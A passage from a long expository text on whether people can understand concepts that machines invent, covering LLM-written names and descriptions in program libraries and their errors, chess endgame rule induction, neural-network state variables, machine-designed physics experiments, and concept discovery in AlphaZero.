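`fn_42 = (or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`

GPT-3.5 named one function `vowel_regex` ("regex" is programmers' shorthand for a text pattern) and described it as a pattern that matches any vowel. A later function, `fn_51`, uses "not `vowel_regex`" to pick out consonants. A program that replaces a word's first consonant with "iq" reads `fn_51 'i' 'q' word` before documentation and `replace_consonant_with_substring 'i' 'q' word` afterwards.

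This is a clear improvement, but GPT-3.5 had English descriptions of the tasks that use `fn_42` to work from. Those descriptions contain the word "vowel", which doesn't appear in the function's code. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody could write such descriptions.

### What the names did for the language model

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on 500 text-editing tasks, 103 questions about scenes of coloured objects, and 111 drawing tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across three runs.

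| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, library with placeholder names | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, library with names and descriptions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO in full | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

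A library with placeholder names made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. On text editing, its average score fell by 22.9 points. Grand and colleagues report a drop of 30.6 points, but that figure compares the best runs. They suspect that the placeholders hid what the example programs were doing. Replacing the placeholders with names and descriptions recovered 9.7 of the lost points. It added 2.3 points on scene tasks, well within the variation between runs, and made no difference on drawing tasks.

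Even with documentation, the language model did worse at text editing with the library than without it. The full system did best, but its lead over a language model with systematic search and no library was large only on drawing, where results varied widely between runs. Grand and colleagues did not test the full system without documentation, so we don't know how much the names contributed to its scores.

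These experiments measure whether names help a language model write further programs. No human readers took part, so the results don't show whether a person can work out from a name what a function does. Familiar names helped the students in Osnabrück, but those names were correct. A language model can use a function under a wrong name because its prompt includes programs that show how the function works, while a person looking through a library might see only the name and the description.

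### Errors in the published libraries

Grand and colleagues report several errors in LILO's drawing library. The function `double_length_loop_move_rotate` draws a polygon whose sides are all two units long, but according to its description, the length doubles at each step. They also found that GPT-3.5 sometimes reused a phrase that was true of one function when describing another.

The LILO paper prints its text-editing library in full but does not discuss the library's errors. For example, the description of `replace_first_occurrence` says that it finds the first place where one string occurs in a text and puts another string there, an operation many programming languages have. The code instead removes the first letter of the text, whatever it is, and puts both strings in its place, the second one first. Given "banana", "n" and "x", the function should return "baxana" according to its description,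 but it returns "xnanana".

Six of the ten descriptions in the same library also refer to pieces of text "separated by periods". The functions actually take words apart letter by letter, because a dot in this language matches any letter. Programs often split text at periods, and GPT-3.5 apparently mistook the code for that common pattern, then repeated the mistake from one description to the next.

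Current language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But GPT-3.5 made them when working with ordinary words and letters, where the right description could be written in plain English.

### The nearest familiar word

A language model learns its vocabulary from human text, so it is likely to name a function after a known concept that the function resembles, even if the two differ. LILO's prompt allowed the language model to leave a function unnamed if it couldn't think of a good name, but neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 ever did so. In an unfamiliar domain, where many functions may have no established name, a model that names every function will give readers false confidence.

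Errors are also harder to catch in unfamiliar subjects. In 2025 Gentili and colleagues asked seven language models to name relations in logic programs. Three models named every relation in a set of family rules correctly. Arithmetic was harder, and only two models identified both the greatest common divisor and the least common multiple. The researchers also removed 24 names from rules about the structure of molecules. Fourteen people scored the suggested names in other subjects, but not in this one, because that required a chemist. Even with the original names for comparison, the researchers found it difficult to tell whether the new ones were meaningful.

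For example, one of the chemistry rules defines anthracene, which consists of three benzene rings joined in a straight row. The rule's last condition excludes phenanthrene, in which the same three rings meet at an angle. A reader who isn't a chemist might accept "three joined rings" as a name for the rule, though it also covers phenanthrene.

Gentili and colleagues also tested a relation that a learning program had actually invented. The relation holds if a two-way road or a one-way street leads directly from one place to another. Two of the models suggested the name `is_connected`, which the researchers considered appropriate. But most readers would expect a connection to work in both directions, which isn't true of this relation when the street is one-way.

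In 1976, when programmers still chose names by hand, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote an essay warning about suggestive names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott thought the researcher was "merely begging the question" and might mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott advised naming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it implemented some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in a short account of the essay, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

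Library learners already follow this advice, since `fn_42` is as arbitrary a name as G0034. Automatic documentation does the opposite by adding descriptive names. McDermott's researcher named the loop after what he hoped it would do, while a language model has the advantage of being given finished code and examples of its use. But nobody has checked whether the model's description of the function is correct.

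Plainer names can be less informative. McDermott thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", according to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*. That name describes the program's method without implying anything about what it can achieve. LILO's `turtle_loop_move_rotate` also describes a method, and Grand and colleagues criticize it as uninformative because it describes how the pen moves but omits that the function draws polygons. A name based on purpose is more informative but also more likely to be wrong.

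### Predicting outputs from the name

One can test a name by hiding the code and asking readers to predict what the function will do. LILO's scene library contains a good candidate, `filter_objects_by_color`. According to its description, it returns the objects in a list that have a given colour. The code does this in a roundabout way:

- Make a working copy of the list.
- Take each object in the original list in turn. Wherever the working copy contains an object of the wrong colour, replace it with the object whose turn it is.

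Here is what happens in a scene with a red cube and a blue cube:

| Colour requested | Working copy at the start | After the red cube's turn | After the blue cube's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red, blue | red, red | red, red |
| Blue | red, blue | red, blue | blue, blue |
| Green | red, blue | red, red | blue, blue |

Apart from repeats, the function returns the correct objects for red and blue. For green, it returns a blue cube when it should return an empty list. Another function in the same library has the same description and correctly returns an empty list. The mistake doesn't show up in tasks such as "find the gray rubber thing", which assume that there is one.

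The error also affects functions that call this one. `count_remaining_objects_by_color_and_shape` uses it to answer questions such as how many cubes would be left if you removed the green things. In this scene the answer is two, but the function removes the blue cube and returns one.

A reader who saw only the name and the description would predict an empty list for green, and running the code would show the prediction was wrong. As in the tests by Muggleton and colleagues, the code supplies the correct answers, so the method also works in unfamiliar domains. To find out how much the name contributes, researchers could give a second group the same examples of the function's behaviour with a placeholder instead of the name.

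If a function's behavior doesn't match its name on one input in a hundred, a test on 20 random inputs will miss the problem about 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 300 inputs. It is better to write a second program from the description alone, run both programs on many inputs, and show readers the cases where their outputs differ.

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) automated a similar test for ordinary software. They first checked 540 descriptions that three language models had written for functions in Java programs. About a fifth of GPT-4's descriptions contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and at least half of those by StarCoder, an open model. For example, one function returns "not a number" when a certain input isn't positive, but according to its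 description it would stop with an error. Nine existing methods for judging descriptions, including asking a language model whether the description matched the code, could not reliably separate the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones.

In their own method, a language model sees the description and the function's name and inputs, but not the code that does the work. It turns the description into statements of the form "when this happens, the function does that", and writes three tests for each. The researchers run the tests and calculate

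score = number of passes − *w* × number of failures

where *w* sets how heavily a failure counts. Suppose that tests pass 90% of the time if the description is accurate and 80% if it isn't. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the description is accurate by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. It takes about six passes to make up for one failure. In the experiments, the score worked best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass, because a single false detail makes a description inaccurate even if the rest is right.

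The method did better than the nine others but was far from reliable. A threshold that rejected 46% of the descriptions that misstated the code's behaviour also rejected 28% of the accurate ones. The error rates are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The functions also had meaningful names from their human programmers, which a machine's library would not have.

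### Concepts without code

Some systems keep a library of concepts written in ordinary language rather than code. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) describes one called LaSR, which searches for equations that fit a set of data. It builds on PySR, a program that improves equations by making random changes and keeping the best results. In LaSR's main experiment, a language model made about 1% of the changes, guided by concepts from the library. After each round, the language model compared the best equations with the worst and wrote down what the best ones had in common. It then combined existing concepts into new ones.

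LaSR found 72 of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while PySR alone found 59. Giving PySR ten hours per equation raised its total only to 62. The concepts LaSR recorded therefore seem to have helped its search, but a reader would learn very little from them. While looking for the equation for an electric field, LaSR recorded that good expressions show a "balance between mathematical operations such as multiplication, division, and trigonometric functions". This is true of many equations in physics, so nobody could use it to predict which one LaSR would find.

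LaSR keeps every new concept because Grayeli and colleagues had no good way to measure whether a concept is right. They acknowledge that concepts may be wrong or contradict one another, and that a concept that improves the search might still mislead scientists. They evaluated the library only by the equations it helped to find. A reader can check LILO's descriptions against the code they describe, but LaSR's concepts have no code to check them against.

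LaSR also relied on familiar notation. When the researchers removed the names of the variables, its performance dropped substantially, partly because a symbol such as *θ* suggests an angle and therefore trigonometry. On 41 artificial equations with arbitrary variables, LaSR scored 0.913 and PySR 0.070, where 1 is a perfect fit. This comparison favours LaSR, because the researchers had selected equations on which PySR did badly. Neither system recovered any of the true equations, even though LaSR's formulas fit the data well.

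### New terms from old ones

Human vocabulary need not limit what a language model can name, because people often make new terms from old ones. Scientists name new things this way, and researchers have also coined words for concepts in neural networks. The term "half-life" combines two everyday words to name the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays. Someone who knew only the name might expect nothing to be left after two half-lives, but a quarter remains. Physics students avoid this mistake because they learn the definition along with the name.

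LILO can build terms in the same way, as when it defined consonants as letters that are not vowels. But `vowel_regex` lists only lower-case letters, so the "A" in "Apple" would count as a consonant. A reader who unfolds the function can see this and correct the name or add a warning to the description.

LaSR's new terms have no such definitions. LaSR prompts a language model to combine concepts into ideas "unique and interesting enough to amaze the world's best mathematicians". One result was "Temperature-Driven Phase Transitions in Dynamical Systems". Physicists know these words, but nothing specifies which equations the concept covers, so a reader can't tell whether it applies in a new case.

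The safest new terms restate the definition. In one prompt, Grand and colleagues use the name `multiply_and_add_three` for the pattern in Stitch's introductory example, which adds three to the product of two numbers. Anyone who reads this name can correctly predict the output for every input, such as 11 for 2 and 4, but learns no more about the function's purpose than they would from the code.

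## Programs and variables found in fields without ready concepts

A chess endgame is the last stage of a game, when only a few pieces remain. A computer can solve a small endgame completely by starting from positions that are already won and working backwards until it has a result for every legal position. The table this produces is always right but contains no explanations. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to turn such tables into rules that expert chess players could follow, but for some endgames even the experts had no concepts that explained the results.

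### Correct but opaque decision trees

Ross Quinlan's 1979 program ID3 learns a decision tree from examples. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) illustrates it with the decision whether to use an umbrella. Each example records the weather, whether you are sheltered and whether you are already soaked. The finished tree tests the weather first. In dry or blustery weather, you leave the umbrella closed. In wet weather, the tree checks whether you are sheltered and, if not, whether you are already soaked. At each branch, ID3 chooses the test that leaves the least uncertainty about the remaining examples.

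Quinlan applied this method to chess, and by 1983 his trees ran five times faster than the best human-written programs for the same job. But Shapiro, who worked with Donald Michie in Edinburgh, complained that machine-made rules had so far been "opaque to the user". He wanted rules that a person could understand and check in their head against any position.

Shapiro's harder test was a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The task is to decide, for each of the 209,718 legal positions with White to move, whether White can win. The chess masters he consulted believed that nobody could write down a complete rule, because they could not consciously examine so much of their skill.

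ID3 easily found correct rules once people had written tests for features of a chess position, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. The positions produced 3,196 different combinations of test results, and 175 examples were enough to grow a tree that classified every position correctly. Shapiro grew 50 such trees, and all were perfect.

A chess player can understand each question in such a tree, but the arrangement of the questions is hard to understand. ID3 chooses each question by how well it separates the remaining examples, so a question about one threat may follow a question about an unrelated one. A player can trace a path through the tree, but the tree doesn't group the questions into larger concepts that the player could think with.

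### Letting people choose the parts

Shapiro's solution, which he developed with Timothy Niblett, was structured induction:

1. An expert lists the questions that matter most for the whole problem.
2. If a question is too complicated to program directly, the expert treats it as a smaller problem and lists the questions that matter for that.
3. Starting with the smallest problems, the expert supplies examples, and ID3 grows a tree for each.
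4. When the expert is satisfied with a tree, it gets a meaningful name and serves as a single question in the tree above it.

For the rook endgame, this produced nine trees on four levels, and Shapiro kept each tree to fewer than seven questions. Some dealt with ideas chess players already had, such as a threatened checkmate, a double attack and a skewer, in which an attacked piece has to move and exposes another piece behind it. The experts, including the former Scottish champion Danny Kopec, supplied 325 examples.

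When a complete table of the endgame later became available, Shapiro used it to find and correct mistakes in the rules. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table. The programmers had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, by promoting the pawn to a rook instead of a queen. But with the white king on a3, the pawn on a7, the black king on a1 and the black rook on b8, taking the rook and promoting to either piece gives stalemate, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win.

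The finished rules classify every position correctly, and Shapiro turned them into a tutorial manual for an endgame that, as far as he knew, nobody had codified before. The rules used existing chess vocabulary. The machine worked out how to combine the concepts, but people chose them and decided where each one began and ended. Shapiro's experts supplied the concepts first and approved each tree as it was built, so the people who found the rules understandable had also provided the ideas in them. In DreamCoder, by contrast, the machine selects the components and people look for names afterwards.

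This is a good way to get readable rules in a field where experts have useful concepts but cannot say exactly how they apply them. It doesn't help if nobody knows how to divide up the problem.

### A perfect table and its readers

Two endgames tested what experts could learn without such a division. In the first, two bishops play against a knight. Kling and Horwitz described a defensive formation in 1851, and chess books had treated it as safe. In 1983, a table that Ken Thompson had computed at Bell Laboratories showed that the side with the bishops always wins.

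John Roycroft, a leading scholar of endgames, studied one of the longest winning lines and divided it into five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | 12 moves |
| 2 | Black retreats into the 1851 formation | 14 moves |
| 3 | White forces the black king out of it | 8 moves |
| 4 | Black tries repeatedly to rebuild it elsewhere | Over 20 moves |
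| 5 | White wins the knight | 12 moves |

Roycroft could say exactly what White was trying to achieve in the third phase, because he could use the old formation as a landmark. The fourth phase had no such landmark. He called it "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and noted that it was not in any textbook. He also played a contest against the table after preparing with little access to it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he had mastered only part of the endgame.

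They then chose an endgame they expected to be harder, queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters and analysts a winning line of 71 moves, with perfect play by both sides, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and all asked to remain anonymous.

They disagreed on how to divide the game into phases. One saw none. Another saw four, ending at moves 5, 24, 60 and 71. The third saw three, ending at moves 10, 43 and 71, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

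The master who saw four phases gave by far the fullest account. He explained much of the play by the "squeeze", in which Black has to move and give ground, but admitted that he could not define it precisely and that one might say every White move sets one up. A player can't use a term that applies to every move to choose between moves. He also saw no pattern for finding the manoeuvres in the right order. He wondered whether the phases were "really there" or whether people invented them to make the game easier to describe.

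Still, the master thought the example would help players. Knowing that the queen could win almost every time, they would keep trying where they might once have agreed to a draw. This knowledge is useful, but it comes from the table's results and doesn't require understanding the moves.

The exercise is weak evidence about how people would read a machine's concepts for this endgame, because there were only three replies, each master saw only one line of play, and a table contains no definitions for them to unfold. It does show why structured induction would have been hard to use here. Experts who could not agree on the parts of a single game would have struggled to supply parts for the whole problem.

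### A concept that needs a name from its user

Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that in such fields the machine would have to invent the intermediate concepts itself. Their laboratory already had a program that could do this, Stephen Muggleton's CIGOL. They began with an easy test, in which CIGOL had to learn which chess positions with two kings and a white rook were illegal.

The user entered two illegal positions, one with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, and the other with the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL invented a relation, p39, that held for the pairs (4, 5) and (5, 6), and rewrote its rule so that a position of this kind was illegal if p39 held for the rows of the two kings. It then prompted the user to name p39, and the user typed "adjacent".

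At that point, the name "adjacent" was broader than the definition of p39. Rows 5 and 4 are also adjacent, but p39 did not yet include that pair. The two examples would have fitted "successor" equally well, and Michie and Hayes-Michie remark that a user in another field might have chosen that name. The user picked "adjacent" because anyone who plays chess knows that kings may not stand next to each other.

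CIGOL let the user either give a new relation a meaningful name or reject it as not useful. Michie and Hayes-Michie saw this as a way to keep the results comprehensible. But in an unfamiliar domain, this choice would tend to remove the concepts that people lack. A user who could not think of a name would have to either reject a relation that might be valuable or give it a name that might be wrong.

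The researchers also ran the program without a user and had it accept every proposal automatically. This usually let incorrect generalizations into the rules. The user had therefore been checking the concepts as well as naming them, and could do so only because the subject was familiar. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, published in August 2026, the problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify is still unresolved.

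### Four variables for a double pendulum

In all these endgames, readers at least knew what a king or a rook was. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) started without such ready concepts. They gave a neural network videos of moving objects and no list of quantities to measure. The aim was to find state variables, a set of numbers that fully describes what a system is doing at a given moment. Two are enough for a swinging pendulum, its angle and the speed at which the angle is changing, while a single frame of the video contains 49,152 numbers.

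The method first trains a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two. In doing so, the network compresses each pair of frames into a shorter list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Chen and colleagues estimated the number of independent variables from the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within reach if the points lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2<sup>*d*</sup> if there are *d* independent variables. A second network then compresses each list into that many variables, from which it must be able to rebuild the original list.

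Physicists already describe the double pendulum, in which one rigid arm hangs from the end of another, with four variables: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The estimated number of variables was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own institution. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave four. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given five, so this step relied on a little physics that the network had not learned.

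The researchers then tried to interpret the four variables. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Boyuan Chen said the team was confident the variables were valid because they led to good predictions, but that "we don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking".

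The four variables did contain much of the familiar information, even though two of them have no familiar meaning by themselves. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to calculate the usual quantities from all four together, and it recovered them approximately. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. As with the natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell, a set of variables can determine a concept without a person being able to see the concept in them.

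The variables also changed each time the researchers restarted the program, although their number, a measure of the system's complexity, stayed the same. Someone who had worked out what one run's variables meant would therefore have had to start again with the next run's.

Other videos had no standard answer to compare with. The program found eight variables for an inflatable dancing figure outside a car lot, eight for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. These numbers give some idea of how complicated each system is, but we cannot work out from them what to measure.

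### Where unfolding ends

A simple pendulum shows why good variables can be hard to read. For small swings, and with time in suitable units, the angle *θ* and the angular velocity *ω* follow two equations:

rate of change of *θ* = *ω*  and  rate of change of *ω* = −*θ*

Now suppose that a machine describes the same pendulum with *u* = *θ* + *ω* and *v* = *θ* − *ω*. These variables contain the same information, and they follow equations of the same form:

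rate of change of *u* = −*v*  and  rate of change of *v* = *u*

The two pairs of equations have the same description length and predict the motion equally well, so neither criterion gives a reason to prefer the angle. But a person can see an angle in the video, while *u* is an angle added to a speed. Someone who knew the formula for *u* could translate it back. Chen and colleagues had no such formula because a neural network calculated their variables from the pixels.

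*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) addresses part of the problem by requiring the variables to change smoothly over time. Without this requirement, the space of variables is highly disorganized. Smooth variables make it easier to follow how a system moves from one state to another, but they may still not correspond to anything a person would think of measuring.

If a library learner started from such variables, unfolding its functions would end at them, as it ended at "q1" and "q2" in the imaginary chemistry. The variables themselves would be defined only by the weights of a neural network. A library can therefore be no more readable than its primitives. From the written definitions, a reader could learn how the machine combines these variables but not what they measure.

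Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar problem on a much larger scale. He considers a hypothetical AI that builds its model of the world from scratch, roughly as he thinks the human brain does. The model would be a vast structure of linked, unlabeled patterns. Even if people could print out every link, they would learn only how one unlabeled pattern relates to another.

A reader can also find out what an unnamed variable means by collecting the moments when it is high or low and looking at the video. People learn many everyday words this way, from examples rather than definitions. But the reader then depends on the examples, as someone studying an ordinary neural network does, and the written equations help little.

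### Detectors made of familiar parts

Physicists have had more success with machine-made designs whose parts they know. A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO splits a laser beam, sends it down two long arms and recombines it. A passing wave slightly changes the arms' lengths, which alters the recombined light. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters.

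The researchers started with a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. The search program, Urania, could adjust distances, laser power and the amount of light each part lets through. It could in effect remove a mirror by making it fully transparent, so one grid could represent a huge number of layouts. A three-by-three grid had up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid had 463. For comparison, the researchers optimized the planned LIGO Voyager detector for each range of frequencies, so a Urania design could outperform it only by having a different layout.

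After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found dozens of designs that did better in simulation. Krenn and colleagues count 50, although their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimized LIGO, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people".

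The researchers made the designs readable by simplifying them. They set each mirror and beam splitter to let through as much or as little light as possible. If the detector's sensitivity hardly changed, the part was unnecessary and they kept that setting. They also removed unneeded spaces between parts, and replaced a group of mirrors with a single mirror when the group only shifted the phase of the light. Then they optimized the remaining design again.

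Adhikari's team needed months to understand one design, which sent light through an extra three-kilometre section before it reached the detector. They eventually connected it with theoretical ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. So few people knew these ideas well that the team had to rediscover the connection.

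The design for detecting supernovae required more new work. It contains a small cavity between two mirrors that weigh only ten grams, so the light pushes them back and forth. To see what this motion contributed, Krenn and colleagues reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding relatively little noise. The researchers recognized this as an optical spring, an effect physicists had already studied in LIGO's layout, but described its form here as a new generalization.

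The third design that the researchers explain in detail, for observing what happens after two neutron stars merge, was the least intuitive. To make it more readable, they accepted a simpler version with half the sensitivity of the original. Their explanation therefore covers only the simpler design, and some of the original's advantage may come from parts they left out.

The paper explains three designs in detail and identifies features that several others share. Nanowerk (2025) reports that Urania also rediscovered many known techniques. The Debrief describes many of the tricks in the collection as still baffling and quotes Krenn as saying that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done".

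### Better notation and a formula without a story

Krenn's earlier work on quantum experiments suggests that notation can greatly affect how easily people understand a machine's designs. According to Scientific American, he and his colleagues took days or weeks to understand designs from his first program, MELVIN, but could understand those from its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. They had gained experience in the meantime, so the change in software may not explain all of the improvement.

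A later program, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph whose points and lines stand for features such as the paths of photons. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never met, so that they share a single quantum state. Physicists had known one method since 1993. PyTheus produced a simpler design that looked nothing like it, and Krenn was at first convinced it must be wrong.

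The team found that the design used ideas from multiphoton interference, another area of quantum optics. A mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing reported that it did. To understand the design, the researchers had to combine two areas they had treated as separate, but they already had the concepts for both.

A formula can use familiar symbols and still lack an explanation. Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, based on observable properties of nearby clumps. It fits the data better than one that people had devised. Physicists know what goes into the formula and can calculate the result, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that "it's lacking the story about how you get there".

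If physicists knew why the formula worked, they could predict whether it should also hold in an earlier period of the universe or under a different theory of dark matter. Without that explanation, they have to test it in each new case.

### Programs that predict choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists have recently used similar searches to find models of how people and animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, the subject chooses repeatedly between options that pay off at different rates. A standard model assumes that the subject keeps an expected value *V* for each option and updates it after every reward *r*:

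new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *α* sets the speed of learning. If *V* is 0.5, the reward is 1 and *α* is 0.2, the new value is 0.6. The correction is always proportional to the surprise, *r* − *V*. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) used a method for discovering equations and concluded that human learning is not linear in this way, so twice the surprise need not produce twice the correction. The claim is new, but anyone who understands the standard equation can understand what has changed.

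Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to search for whole programs. In FunSearch, a language model writes variations on the best programs found so far. The adapted system fits each new program's adjustable numbers to recorded choices and measures how well the program predicts behaviour. For each species studied (humans, rats and fruit flies), the researchers found programs that did better than the best existing models. They report that the programs "can readily be interpreted" as hypotheses about how the subjects think.

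A May 2026 preprint, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, adds a preference for simplicity. Its method, DataDIVER, looks for programs that are short and fit the data well. The researchers report that these programs reveal new mechanisms and connect explicitly with existing theories.

These results are encouraging because the programs improved on models that specialists had developed by hand. But researchers in the field had long used concepts such as expected value, surprise and learning rate, and in the work with FunSearch, a language model trained on human text wrote the programs. When a program connects with existing theory, specialists can recognize most of it and concentrate on the part that is new. The people who judged the programs easy to interpret also developed the methods, so they know both the field and the software well.

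### Recognition and new work

The table compares the cases by the symbols that readers had to start from and by how far they got.

| Result | Basic symbols | Explained? | How readers got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the rook endgame | Chess features | Yes | Experts chose the concepts in advance |
| Table for two bishops against a knight | Chess positions | Partly | New work around a known formation |
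| Table for a queen against two bishops | Chess positions | No | Recognized manoeuvres but not a method |
| Variables for the double pendulum | Unnamed | Partly | Recognized two of four, loosely |
| Detector designs | Optical parts | Three in detail | Recognized older theory and extended it |
| New way to entangle photons | Optical parts | Yes | Recognized ideas from a neighbouring area |
| Dark-matter formula | Observable quantities | No | Can calculate with it |
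| Models of reward learning | Terms from psychology | Yes, according to their developers | Recognized existing theory, with new parts |

In four of the eight cases, readers could explain either the whole result or its main examples. All four started from public symbols, and people explained them using concepts that somebody already had. This still took important new work, mostly finding the right existing concept, combining two or extending one. None of the cases shows readers building an explanation entirely from concepts that were new to them.

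Public symbols alone were not enough to make a result understandable, as the queen endgame and the dark-matter formula show. Only the double pendulum had unnamed basic symbols, so we can't tell from these cases how often such symbols would keep readers from understanding a result. The cases are also not a random sample, because researchers are more likely to publish results they can explain, and Krenn and colleagues chose which of their designs to simplify and describe.

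The same bias can affect a single reader. The master who wrote the longest account of the queen endgame noted that he had seen only known manoeuvres. He thought it possible that the computer had played new ones and that "for just this reason I have failed to perceive them".

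## New concepts taken from neural networks

The masters who studied the queen endgame each saw one line of perfect play and had to find its ideas themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave chess experts more help. They searched a neural network for concepts that human games seem to lack, then showed the experts several positions illustrating each one. The experts received no names or definitions, so the study tests what people can learn from a neural representation that nobody has put into words.

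### A concept as a direction in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries promising lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found that the network's internal activity can be used to accurately predict many human chess concepts. But this method only works for concepts that researchers already know.

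Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead. When the search prefers one line of play to another, something that the network represents more strongly along the chosen line may be the reason. The researchers looked for that reason in the form of a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept. For each concept, they looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

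minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t* up to *T*

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the list of numbers in one layer of the network at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> is the list at the same step of a rejected line. The dot product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero.

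Suppose a layer has only three numbers, (4, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 3, 2) on the rejected one. The condition as written allows a vector of zeros, so we also require the chosen line to score at least 1 higher. The condition becomes 3*v*<sub>1</sub> − 2*v*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is (1/3, 0, 0), which uses only the first number. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each.

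Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves, and required *v* to favour the chosen line over all of them. When AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

### Teachable and new

To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of it preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, so it should score about 61% against the other. This method still produced many vectors that represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

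One filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

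In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, the student learned more from training on the concept's positions than on random ones. Training on the concept's positions also improved the student more on random positions than random training did. The selected positions were therefore better training in general, as well as for the concept.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions of activity from each set. They then measured how well *k* directions from each set could reproduce the concept vector:

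novelty = min<sub>*β*</sub> ‖*v* − Σ *β*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>human</sup>‖<sup>2</sup> − min<sub>*γ*</sub> ‖*v* − Σ *γ*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>AZ</sup>‖<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the smallest possible error using directions *u*<sub>*i*</sub> from human games, and the second is the smallest possible error using directions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

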